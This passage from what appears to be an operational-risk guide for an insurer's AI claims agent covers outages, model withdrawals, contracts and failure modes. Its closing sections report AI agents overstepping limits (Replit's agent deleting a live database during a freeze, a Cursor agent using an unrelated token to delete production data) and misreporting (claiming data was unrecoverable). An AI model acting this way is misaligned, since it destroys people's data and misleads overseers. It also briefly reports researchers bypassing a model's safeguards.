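If the claims agent had used Claude's API, it would have stopped at 2:23 p.m. British time and stayed down until the office closed at five, leaving about 330 claims waiting. A fallback to OpenAI's API might have worked, because OpenAI's notice listed ChatGPT and Codex but not the API. The insurer could not have been sure of this at the time. Duke University's IT office, in its log *AI* (2026), treated the incident as possibly affecting any application that relied on OpenAI's models.

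A provider can also lose capacity without any technical fault, as the Memphis lease illustrates. Musk has said that SpaceX reserves the right to reclaim the computers if Anthropic's AI engages in actions that "harm humanity". In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic. Anthropic's customers are indirectly exposed to the same risk, as they are when a government restricts access to a model.

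### Coincidence or common cause

On 4 September the companies' status pages gave availability over the previous 90 days as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai, the website through which people use Claude. If the two fail independently, the share of time in which both are down is

0.36% × 0.6% = 0.00216%,

or about 3 minutes in 90 days. On 3 September alone they were down together for at least 34 minutes, counting from 7:43 until OpenAI's fix at 8:17. If ChatGPT's trouble lasted until 9:55, the overlap ran until Claude recovered at 9:16, which makes 93 minutes. That is the figure Ticong (2026) reached in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

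An overlap 12 to 33 times as long as predicted does not prove a shared cause, because the predicted three minutes is only an average. Two independent services could go for years without overlapping outages and then be down together for an hour. At that average, a 34-minute overlap would happen about once in three years and a 93-minute overlap about once in eight. Journalists also examined these 90 days because the overlap had happened, so the period was not chosen at random.

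Chance is a much weaker explanation for three simultaneous failures than for two. If Grok is down 0.5% of the time (an illustrative figure) and the three services fail independently, all three would be down together for about one second in 90 days, and a triple overlap of 34 minutes would happen about once in 600 years. If all the outages fell within the same 40 hours of each week, such an overlap would happen about once in 34 years. If the Memphis outage took down both Claude and Grok, only ChatGPT's outage would have to coincide by chance, and coincidences of that kind happen every few years.

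So the event is fair evidence that at least two of the three services relied on something in common that morning, but it can't show what that was or how often the shared part will fail.

Chu and colleagues provide a longer but partial record. They saw no correlation between different companies' outages and concluded that users could back up one provider with another, but their counts don't clearly support this. ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude had one (24%), compared with 11% of all days. If the outages were independent, we would expect about three such days, and seven or more only about 4% of the time. Part of the excess may arise because both services fail more often on weekdays.

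The same data contain no sign of a link between outages of OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs, which matter more to the insurer. OpenAI's API had an outage on only 1 of the 25 days when Anthropic's did. But 25 days is a small sample, and it dates from before Anthropic rented computers in Memphis.

Outages at different providers can share a cause. During the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, Windows Report found ChatGPT blocked, Copilot unresponsive and Gemini returning errors. An insurer using two of those three as its main model and fallback might have lost access to both, even if the models themselves were working.

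### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for common-cause failures when they can't list them all. The beta-factor model assumes that a fixed share of each component's downtime, called beta (β), comes from causes that stop both components at once. If each is down for a share Q of the time, then

joint downtime = β × Q + ((1 − β) × Q)².

The β × Q term is the time lost to shared causes, and the squared term is the time when separate failures happen to coincide.

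Suppose the insurer's main model and its fallback are each down 0.5% of the time, and a tenth of that downtime comes from shared causes. Those causes stop both models for 0.05% of the time, or about 65 minutes in 90 days. Unrelated outages that happen to overlap add between two and three minutes, bringing the total to about 67 minutes. If all outages were independent, both models would be down together for about 3 minutes.

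The fallback is well worth having, since a single provider with the same record would be down for almost 11 hours. But nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared tenth. If the insurer found two providers that were each down half as often, with β unchanged, joint downtime would fall only by half, to about 33 minutes. If each provider's reliability stayed the same but the shared part fell from a tenth to a hundredth, joint downtime would fall to about 10 minutes. A mediocre fallback on separate infrastructure can therefore be better than an excellent one in the same data centre.

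β is hard to choose. ChatGPT and claude.ai were down for an average of about 620 minutes each in the 90 days to 4 September. If the whole overlap on 3 September had a shared cause, β for that period was between about 5% and 15%. That range is probably too high for a typical quarter, because this one included a famous overlap. An assessor could reasonably try 1%, 10% and 20% and see whether the decision changes.

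The model also assumes that both components are equally reliable and that a shared cause stops both completely, but a provider that rents from four cloud companies may lose only some of its capacity. Like the earlier calculations, it produces an average, so it can't show whether any one joint outage would exceed the insurer's limit.

### Questions for a provider

Notebookcheck observes that outsiders can hardly tell which AI services share a dependency. The insurer has to ask, and should put the same questions to the provider of its fallback so that it can compare the answers:

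- Which cloud companies, regions and data centres run the exact model we will use? If one of them stops, does our traffic move elsewhere automatically, and is there enough spare capacity for it?
- Which outside companies handle login, web addresses and traffic filtering for the API?
- Who can end your agreements for computing capacity, and with how much notice?
- What counts as downtime in your availability figure, and does a partial outage count in full?
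- How long was each outage of more than an hour in the past year, and what caused it?
- After an outage, how soon will you send us a written account of the cause?

Some providers will refuse to answer, particularly about data centres. The insurer can then assume that the main model and the fallback share whatever neither provider will discuss, and use a higher β.

### How far to trust a status page

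A provider's status page is the best public record of its outages, and Chu and colleagues argue that companies would find it difficult to hide large ones. The page is much less useful for warning customers promptly. On 3 September, OpenAI opened its incident at 7:58, 15 minutes after the routing error began, and the claims agent would have handled about 31 claims in that time.

The availability percentages need even more careful interpretation. OpenAI says on its status page that its figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, and that an individual customer's experience may differ. Providers may also give partial outages less weight. Chu and colleagues found that OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute. By that method, the 1,675 minutes of partial outage in their data for Anthropic's API would count as 502, raising its availability from about 99.7%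 to 99.9%.

Availability figures may leave out some errors. On 4 September OpenAI's page listed Codex as 100% available over a 90-day period that included the errors of 25 July and 3 September. OpenAI presumably did not class those errors as downtime, but a buyer who saw only the percentage would conclude that Codex had not failed in that time.

A buyer also cannot count on learning why a service failed. Only 6% of the incident reports that Chu and colleagues studied included an account, written afterwards, of what caused the incident.

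Sites that collect complaints from users, such as Downdetector, often react sooner, as they did on 3 September. But their totals depend heavily on how popular a service is. That day ChatGPT drew about 25 times as many reports as Claude at its peak, although Claude's trouble lasted longer. Such sites can also fail at the same time as the services they track. During the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, Downdetector had trouble for about 22 hours, according to IsDown's *Outage in Ookla* (2025). Cloudflare's status page also went down briefly, as Devine noted in *ChatGPT was completely down*.

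The insurer can avoid most of these problems by keeping its own record. If its software sends a made-up claim to the main model and the fallback every minute and logs whether each responds, the insurer will know within a minute or two when either stops responding. After a year, it can also calculate from the log how often both fail at the same time.

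## Losing a model through law, retirement or a provider's decision

A model can become unavailable even when its servers work normally, because a government forbids its use, the provider retires it, or the customer loses its account. Engineers can't repair a loss of this kind, so it tends to last much longer than an outage. In June 2026, a government order made Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 unavailable for about 18 days. By comparison, Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) reports a 48-minute outage of the model on 21 July, and its *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports one of 2 hours 46 minutes on 24 August.

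### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as more capable than any model the company had made generally available, so customers had a reason to adopt it quickly.

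At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a directive under export controls, the laws that restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular AI model on national security grounds.

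The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that less capable models could do the same in its tests. Either way, a customer using the model to settle claims could not have foreseen the order.

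New chat sessions switched to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, and API calls to Fable 5 returned errors, according to the unofficial newsletter Claude Marketplaces. An agent calls the model again at each step, so one in the middle of a task would have stopped at its next call. The claims agent might have sent a payment but been unable to write the reply. Whoever took over the claim might then have paid it again, unless the insurer's software had recorded the payment.

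Buying the model through another company gave no protection from the suspension. Amazon said in a notice, copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Vercel, which runs a gateway to many companies' models, told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know whether or when access would return. IsDown labelled the incident "minor" in its copies of Amazon's notice and Anthropic's, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). An organisation that had set its alerts to ignore minor incidents would have missed it.

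Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft waited longer. The model's behaviour had also changed, because Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and Opus 4.8 answers those instead. A software team would probably notice the change, but a claims department might not.

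If the claims agent had relied on Fable 5 with no fallback, the insurer would have discovered the problem on Monday morning, because the order arrived at 10:21 p.m. in Britain. By 1 July, the agent would have been unavailable for 12 working days, in which 12,000 claims would have arrived. At 100 claims a day, the handlers would have dealt with 1,200, leaving 10,800 customers waiting. Switching to Opus 4.8 could have prevented most of this if the insurer had already tested it on claims. A more precise order would not have helped a British insurer, because most of its staff are foreign nationals under US law.

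A fallback from a second American provider is only partly independent of this risk. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. An assessor who uses the beta-factor model should therefore count a shared government as a shared cause of failure, like a shared data centre. In both cases the government restricted a company's newest model, so an older model may be safer for work that doesn't need the latest abilities, at least until its provider retires it.

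### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

A separate dispute, between Anthropic and the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), has moved more slowly and lasted much longer. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days (by 2 September).

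The ban covers the department itself and contractors' work for it. The department also ended its contracts with Anthropic and forbade contractors to use the company as a subcontractor on department work, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. A contractor that also has civilian customers would have to separate the two kinds of work, which is difficult if it doesn't know which of its tools contain Claude.

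The government relied on two legal designations, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. A San Francisco judge blocked enforcement of one on 27 March while the case continued, as Metz noted in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In August a judge there found that designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. On 20 November, with the Washington ruling still in force, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case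 Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing.

An organisation's continuity plan should not depend on its provider winning in court. The September judgment came 23 days after the deadline for removing Claude, so its users in the department would already have had to replace it even if Anthropic had won. In April the court had weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

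### Retirement of model versions

Retirement is more predictable than a government order, and an organisation that uses a component for several years will almost certainly face it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, about 13 months after releasing them, and API calls to them then returned errors. That was the Monday after Fable 5 was withdrawn, so an insurer that had kept Opus 4 as its fallback would have lost both models within three days, for unrelated reasons. Version pinning would not have kept Opus 4 available, because a customer can pin a version only for as long as the provider runs it.

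Providers differ in how much notice they give before retiring a model. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days for publicly released models. Amazon promised at least six months in its documentation for Bedrock, the service through which it sells other companies' models, including Claude. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice before it shut down a preview version of GPT-4.5 in July 2025. Providers can revise these policies, so a buyer should ask for the current notice period and have it written into the contract.

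A notice period is long enough only if the organisation can replace the model within it. If the insurer needs, say, six weeks to test a new model on old claims and correct its prompts, 60 days is just enough. The software that connects to the model may also need work. When Claude Sonnet 5 became the default in Anthropic's coding tool, it brought two API changes that could stop existing software from working, according to Claude Marketplaces' *Fable 5 is back worldwide, and Sonnet 5 becomes Claude Code's default* (2026).

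Staff who use a model through a subscription may get less time. On Enterprise plans, Anthropic adds Fable 5.2 seven days after launch to every role that already has a Fable model. Any default set to an older Fable model then moves to the new one, unless an administrator opts out first. If the administrator is on holiday that week, claims handlers could end up using a model nobody at the insurer has tested.

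### Prices, limits and accounts

The claims agent could withstand a large price rise. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If each claim uses 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens (illustrative figures), the model costs 30 cents a claim, or $300 a day. A handler who takes 12 minutes at £30 an hour costs £6 a claim. The model would still be cheaper than the handler if its price rose tenfold. The same increase might make a component unaffordable if it reads thousands of pages to produce one answer.

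Usage limits are harder to deal with, because spending more doesn't always remove them. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions and charge for it through separate credits from 8 July, but postponed the change after complaints (Android Authority, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, 2026). By 20 July it had set different rules for different plans, and it attributed the gradual rollout to unexpectedly high demand (Sood, *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all*, 2026). Customers on some plans could use the model only with credits, and staff on some Enterprise plans lost access altogether if their organisation had not enabled credits.

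These July changes concerned subscriptions. The insurer runs its claims agent through the API and pays for each use, but APIs have limits too, usually on the number of requests or tokens a minute. A limit that is ample for 1,000 claims a day may be too low for the 2,000 that arrive after a storm. The insurer should ask for its limit in writing, and ask how quickly the provider can raise it.

A provider can also change its conditions in a way that some customers can't accept. To use Fable 5, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. An insurer that has promised its customers that no supplier will store their medical details would have to break that promise or choose another model.

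An account suspension may affect only one customer, so the customer can't rely on news reports or status pages for warning. An automated misuse filter might trigger a suspension after reacting to a claimant's description of how an arsonist started a fire. If the insurer uses one account for everything, a suspension would stop both its main agent and its tests. A second account with a cloud company that sells the same model would help, although it would not have helped with the June directive.

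### Takeovers, failures and cancelled models

A change of ownership can turn a supplier into a competitor. TechCrunch reported that in June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf's customers then had to use Claude in other ways or choose another model. The insurer faces this risk if it buys a finished claims agent from a software company, and it should ask whether that company's agreement with the model provider would continue after a takeover.

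A provider that runs out of money may be unable to pay for the computers that run its models. Whoever takes over the business may keep only the profitable products. The insurer can read a public company's accounts, but a small private supplier may have to provide evidence that it can stay in business.

Some planned models never reach customers. Reuters reported that in September 2026, after internal safety tests, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had intended to release in October. An insurer that had planned its claims agent around that model would have had to redesign or delay the agent. It is safer to approve a component based on a model that already exists, and to treat any later model as a change that needs testing.

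### Contract terms and their limits

A contract can give the insurer time, money or information when it loses a model, but each of the usual terms has a gap.

| Contract term | What it gives the insurer | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Availability promise with service credits | A refund of part of the bill if availability falls too low | The refund depends on the bill, which may be far smaller than the loss |
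| Notice of change | Time to test a replacement | A government order can take effect at once |
| Export of data and prompts | Records and instructions to use with another model | The model stays behind, and another may respond differently to the same prompts |
| Help on termination | Continued service for an agreed period | The provider can't continue if the law forbids it or its money has run out |
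| Incident disclosure | An account of what went wrong | The provider can pass on only what it knows, and in June Anthropic knew little |

Providers' contract terms differ most on availability. In 2025 Amazon promised 99.9% availability each month in its agreement for Bedrock. It offered a credit of 10% of the bill if availability fell below that level, 25% if it fell below 99% and 100% if it fell below 95%. Anthropic's standard commercial terms contained no comparable promise.

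Even Amazon's credits would cover little of the insurer's loss. At $300 a day for 22 working days, the model costs $6,600 a month. A four-hour outage reduces availability in a 30-day month to about 99.4%. That earns a $660 credit, but processing the 500 delayed claims by hand costs £3,000. Handling the 12,000 claims from the 12 lost days of June by hand would have cost £72,000, if the insurer could have found the staff. A refund of the whole month's bill would have covered less than a tenth of that. Agreements of this kind also normally exclude events outside the supplier's control.

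The two companies' terms on government orders were much more similar. Anthropic's 2025 terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibited it from supplying, and Amazon's customer agreement let it terminate immediately to comply with a government's request. Most AI providers' agreements contain broad rights of this kind, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Who pulls the plug* (2026). Amazon's longer notice of retirement was therefore no advantage in June.

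A buyer is unlikely to persuade a provider to give up that right, but it can ask for terms that limit the consequences. The insurer could require a call to a named person within an hour of any suspension, which would have given it the weekend to prepare in June. It could also ask to be able to leave without penalty and recover prepaid fees if a suspension lasts more than five working days. A small customer on standard terms may get none of this, and should put more effort into its exit plan.

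### An exit plan

An exit plan sets out how the organisation would stop using a supplier and continue the work. It starts with a list of every place where the organisation uses the model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies affected by the June directive to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback settings. An alias is a general name, such as "latest", that the provider can point to a different model. The insurer's complaints software might use a suspended model through an alias without the insurer realising.

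The plan should name a replacement model that the insurer has already tested, and the person who can order the switch. Greenberg Traurig warns that changing models may itself need a review, because of promises to customers, limits on data handling or industry rules. It is better to finish that review before a suspension than after one. The insurer should also keep its prompts, its decision records and a set of test claims on its own systems, since it may lose access to the provider's systems without warning.

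Two versions of the plan are useful. With 60 days' notice, the insurer can compare several models and move a few claims at a time. With no notice, it needs a replacement good enough to take over some claims the same day. This could be an older model, another provider's model or one the insurer runs on its own computers. In either case, the insurer should record when it switched and which model it used to decide each claim, so that it can find the affected customers if the replacement makes more mistakes.

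### What financial supervisors require

Financial firms have less freedom than other buyers to accept weak terms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, prescribes much of what their contracts with technology suppliers must contain. Every contract must cover termination rights, notice periods, help during incidents and the return of data if the supplier fails. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set measurable performance targets and a transition period during which the supplier keeps working. The firm must also document and test an exit plan for such a service.

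The act also gives EU supervisors direct oversight of the suppliers on which the financial sector depends most. Their first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that mainly develops AI models. Supervisors could therefore examine the data centres that run an EU insurer's claims agent but not the company that decides when to retire the agent's model.

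In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects insurers to have exit plans for their material outsourcing, including plans for a "stressed exit" after a supplier fails. Since January 2025, a separate regime for critical third parties has allowed the Treasury to designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. Designated suppliers must test their resilience and report serious incidents to the regulators. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and urged it to designate AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. Designation would give regulators more information about a supplier, but the insurer would remain responsible for its own service. A British regulator also could not overrule an American export order.

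In its 2024 report *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities in the major economies, listed many firms' dependence on the same few suppliers among the main ways in which AI could make the financial system less stable. A follow-up in October 2025 found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring this dependence and lacked data. An insurer knows even less about its competitors' suppliers. If several insurers lost the same model on the same day, they would all need temporary claims handlers at once, so an exit plan that relies on hiring them could fail.

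## Wrong answers, silent changes and damaging actions

An AI component can do harm even when its servers are running, its model is available and nobody is attacking it. The claims agent might read the wrong policy, pay a claim twice or, if its login allows it, delete records. Many of these failures are silent, so the assessor has to think of them in advance.

The assessor can use a worksheet to record, for each kind of failure, how it happens, a real case, how it would show up, and how long it could stay hidden. Seven kinds cover most of what can go wrong without an attacker: plausible wrong output, loss of accuracy over long inputs, wrong or failed tool calls, lower quality after a provider's change, runaway cost, destructive actions, and errors passed between agents.

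### Two published lists of failures

Researchers have published longer lists, which an assessor can use to look for gaps. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes 15 ways applications built on language models fail. Five are faults in the model's reasoning, such as invented facts and overconfidence. Five come from the input, such as ambiguous instructions and lost context, and five from the surrounding system, such as failed tools and answers that break a business rule. The grouping helps an insurer see which failures it can fix without a better model. Vinay drew the list from earlier publications and did not collect incidents or count how often each failure occurs.

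*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives a list of 14 kinds of failure from the records of systems in which several agents work together. Six experts read the records of 150 runs and noted every kind of failure until further reading turned up no new ones. Three of them then labelled 15 records separately, in three rounds, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model then used the list to label 1,642 runs from seven systems.

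The most common failure was repeating a step already done (15.7%). The next most common were acting differently from the agent's stated reasoning (13.2%), not recognising that the task was finished (12.4%) and disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%). The 14 percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all the failures found rather than the chance that a run will contain a particular failure.

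These shares are rough, because the model that labelled the failures found 77% of those the experts marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported was not on the experts' list. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that models used as judges can give different reasons for the same failed run, even when they are all given the same answer and the correct one. The runs behind the shares also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly on programming and mathematics tasks. The seven systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, but an insurer shouldn't expect those rates from a current model working on claims.

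One finding that does seem to hold for newer models concerns incorrect verification, where an agent checks a wrong result and approves it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to three of these models and found that incorrect verification showed the largest gap between failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, it happened in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

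The two lists are not fully independent, because nine of Vinay's 15 entries cite Cemri and colleagues. Neither list has an entry for destructive actions or for changes that a provider makes, although Vinay discusses provider changes elsewhere. An assessor has to rely on companies' accounts of particular incidents for information on both.

### Wrong output, long inputs and tool calls

A language model produces text that is likely to follow from what it has read, and likely text can be false. Vinay points out that a confident tone makes this worse, because people and later programs skip their checks. Cemri and colleagues studied a run in which ChatDev, a team of agents, wrote an unusable chess program. The reviewing agents made superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but did not test it against the rules of chess. When the researchers added a check against the overall goal of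 the task, ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6% with the same model.

The insurer could make the same mistake. A program that checks only whether each refusal cites a policy clause would approve a refusal that cites the wrong clause.

Accuracy can also fall as the input gets longer. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If a conversation outgrows the window, the software may drop the oldest part, and the model then works without it. Vinay notes that nothing signals the loss. Even when everything fits, irrelevant text can mislead a model, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lists as "context pollution". For example, a customer's thirtieth email about a leak might quote the previous 29, including an estimate that the plumber has since corrected. Neither source measures how much accuracy a claims agent would lose on such an email, so the insurer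 has to test long claims separately from short ones to find out.

Tool calls can fail with an error or return the wrong result, and errors are much easier to notice. If the agent calls a function that doesn't exist, or leaves out a required value, the tool normally returns an error. Cemri and colleagues describe an agent that had the username format needed for a login but did not pass it on to its supervising agent, which tried to log in repeatedly until the task failed. Anyone reading the log would have seen the problem. But if the agent requests policy 40718 instead of 40178, and both exist, the tool returns a genuine record for the wrong customer and the log shows a successful search.

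The mismatch between reasoning and action can also mislead the insurer's staff. A supervisor who reads only the agent's reasoning might see a planned payment of £200 and miss that the agent paid £500. The bank's record is better evidence of the amount paid than the agent's explanation.

### Quality that falls after a provider's change

An insurer can start getting worse answers without changing anything in its own system. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the servers and software running its models that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Pinning the model version would not have helped, because the provider can still change the servers and software that run it.

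The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model, at first 0.8% of them, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic shared work among its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

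On 25 August Anthropic introduced a second fault, a wrong setting on some servers. Models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or made obvious errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault was harder to diagnose. A model chooses each token by calculating the probability of every candidate and drawing from the likeliest. In late August Anthropic rewrote the software that does this and removed a workaround from December 2024, because its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had hidden a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in its Haiku 3.5 model and suspected it in Opus 3, but never reproduced it in Sonnet 4.

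Anthropic tests its models on standard sets of questions and tries changes on a small group of users first, but the tests missed the decline that users were reporting. It gives several reasons for this. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a damaged run could still end in a correct answer. The test scores also varied too much by chance for a small drop to stand out. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different machines, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

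Anthropic began fixing the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault started. Its public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), said on 12 September that the company had found the causes.

A fault that affects a small percentage of requests can affect a larger percentage of claims. If each of the claims agent's five steps makes one request, and 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server independently, about 4% of claims, or 39 a day, include at least one misrouted request. Because the misrouting tended to repeat for the same user, the true number would probably be between 8 and 39. Many of those claims would still have had the correct outcome, which makes the fault harder for the insurer to find.

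Customers who bought Claude through other companies were much less exposed. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's equivalent. As far as Anthropic knows, the other two faults did not affect either service. An insurer that suspects a decline can therefore look for evidence of it by sending the same claims to the same model through two sellers and comparing the results.

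Anthropic had similar trouble in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March it reduced the amount of reasoning that Claude Code does by default, to make it faster. Users preferred better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it tried to save time by clearing old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing it at every turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done what it had done, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
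- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The bug of 26 March had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. The instruction of 16 April had passed weeks of internal testing. These changes affected the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, but not the API. A claims agent built with the SDK might have been affected, while one connected directly to the model would not have been. An assessor should therefore list the provider's toolkit and the model as separate dependencies.

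Both accounts come from Anthropic, but this is weak evidence that its service is worse than others, because a company that publishes less about its faults will appear to have fewer. OpenAI opened an incident on 27 October 2026, and its first notice, in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), named three affected parts of the API but gave no cause. A customer could not tell from the notice whether answers had become worse or only slower.

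### Runaway cost

An agent that can't finish a task may keep trying. Vinay observes that a looping agent doesn't itself signal failure, and that a timeout often reveals the loop. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents in working systems, including endless loops, unlimited retries and exhausted budgets.

The bill can grow faster than the number of attempts, because an agent usually sends the model its whole history each time. Suppose a policy search keeps failing on one claim. For illustration, assume the first attempt sends 20,000 tokens and each later one sends 1,000 more than the one before. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 100 attempts cost about $70 and 200 cost about $239, compared with 30 cents for a normal claim. Doubling the attempts more than triples the cost, which is fragility as Taleb and Douady define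 it.

Providers charge less for text that a model has recently read, through a feature called caching. Caching would reduce these figures, but it can fail too. Anthropic believes that its bug of 26 March also stopped caching from working properly, which would explain why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. An organisation without a spending alert might not notice a loop until the monthly bill arrives.

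### Deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and the agent's instructions required human approval. But the agent could change the live database during development work, so the freeze depended on the agent obeying it.

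The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered it himself. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already described how to return an app, including its database, to an earlier state. The destructive action thus led directly to a plausible but wrong answer when Lemkin most needed a correct one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its restore function and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

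The best documented case from 2026 is that of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Both its founder and its cloud company, Railway, published accounts. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system on Friday 24 April when it hit a login problem. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

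The agent had found a token (a password for software) in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. He writes that Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but a deletion made through this part of its API took effect at once.

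The agent also had instructions against such actions. Crane quotes a rule forbidding irreversible commands to the code store unless the user asked for them, and says the project had its own safety rules. When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. Such explanations, which often feature in news reports, are poor evidence of cause because a model writes them afterwards in the same way as any other text. The Replit agent's statement about restoring data shows how wrong such text can be. The record of the command and the token's permissions are much stronger evidence.

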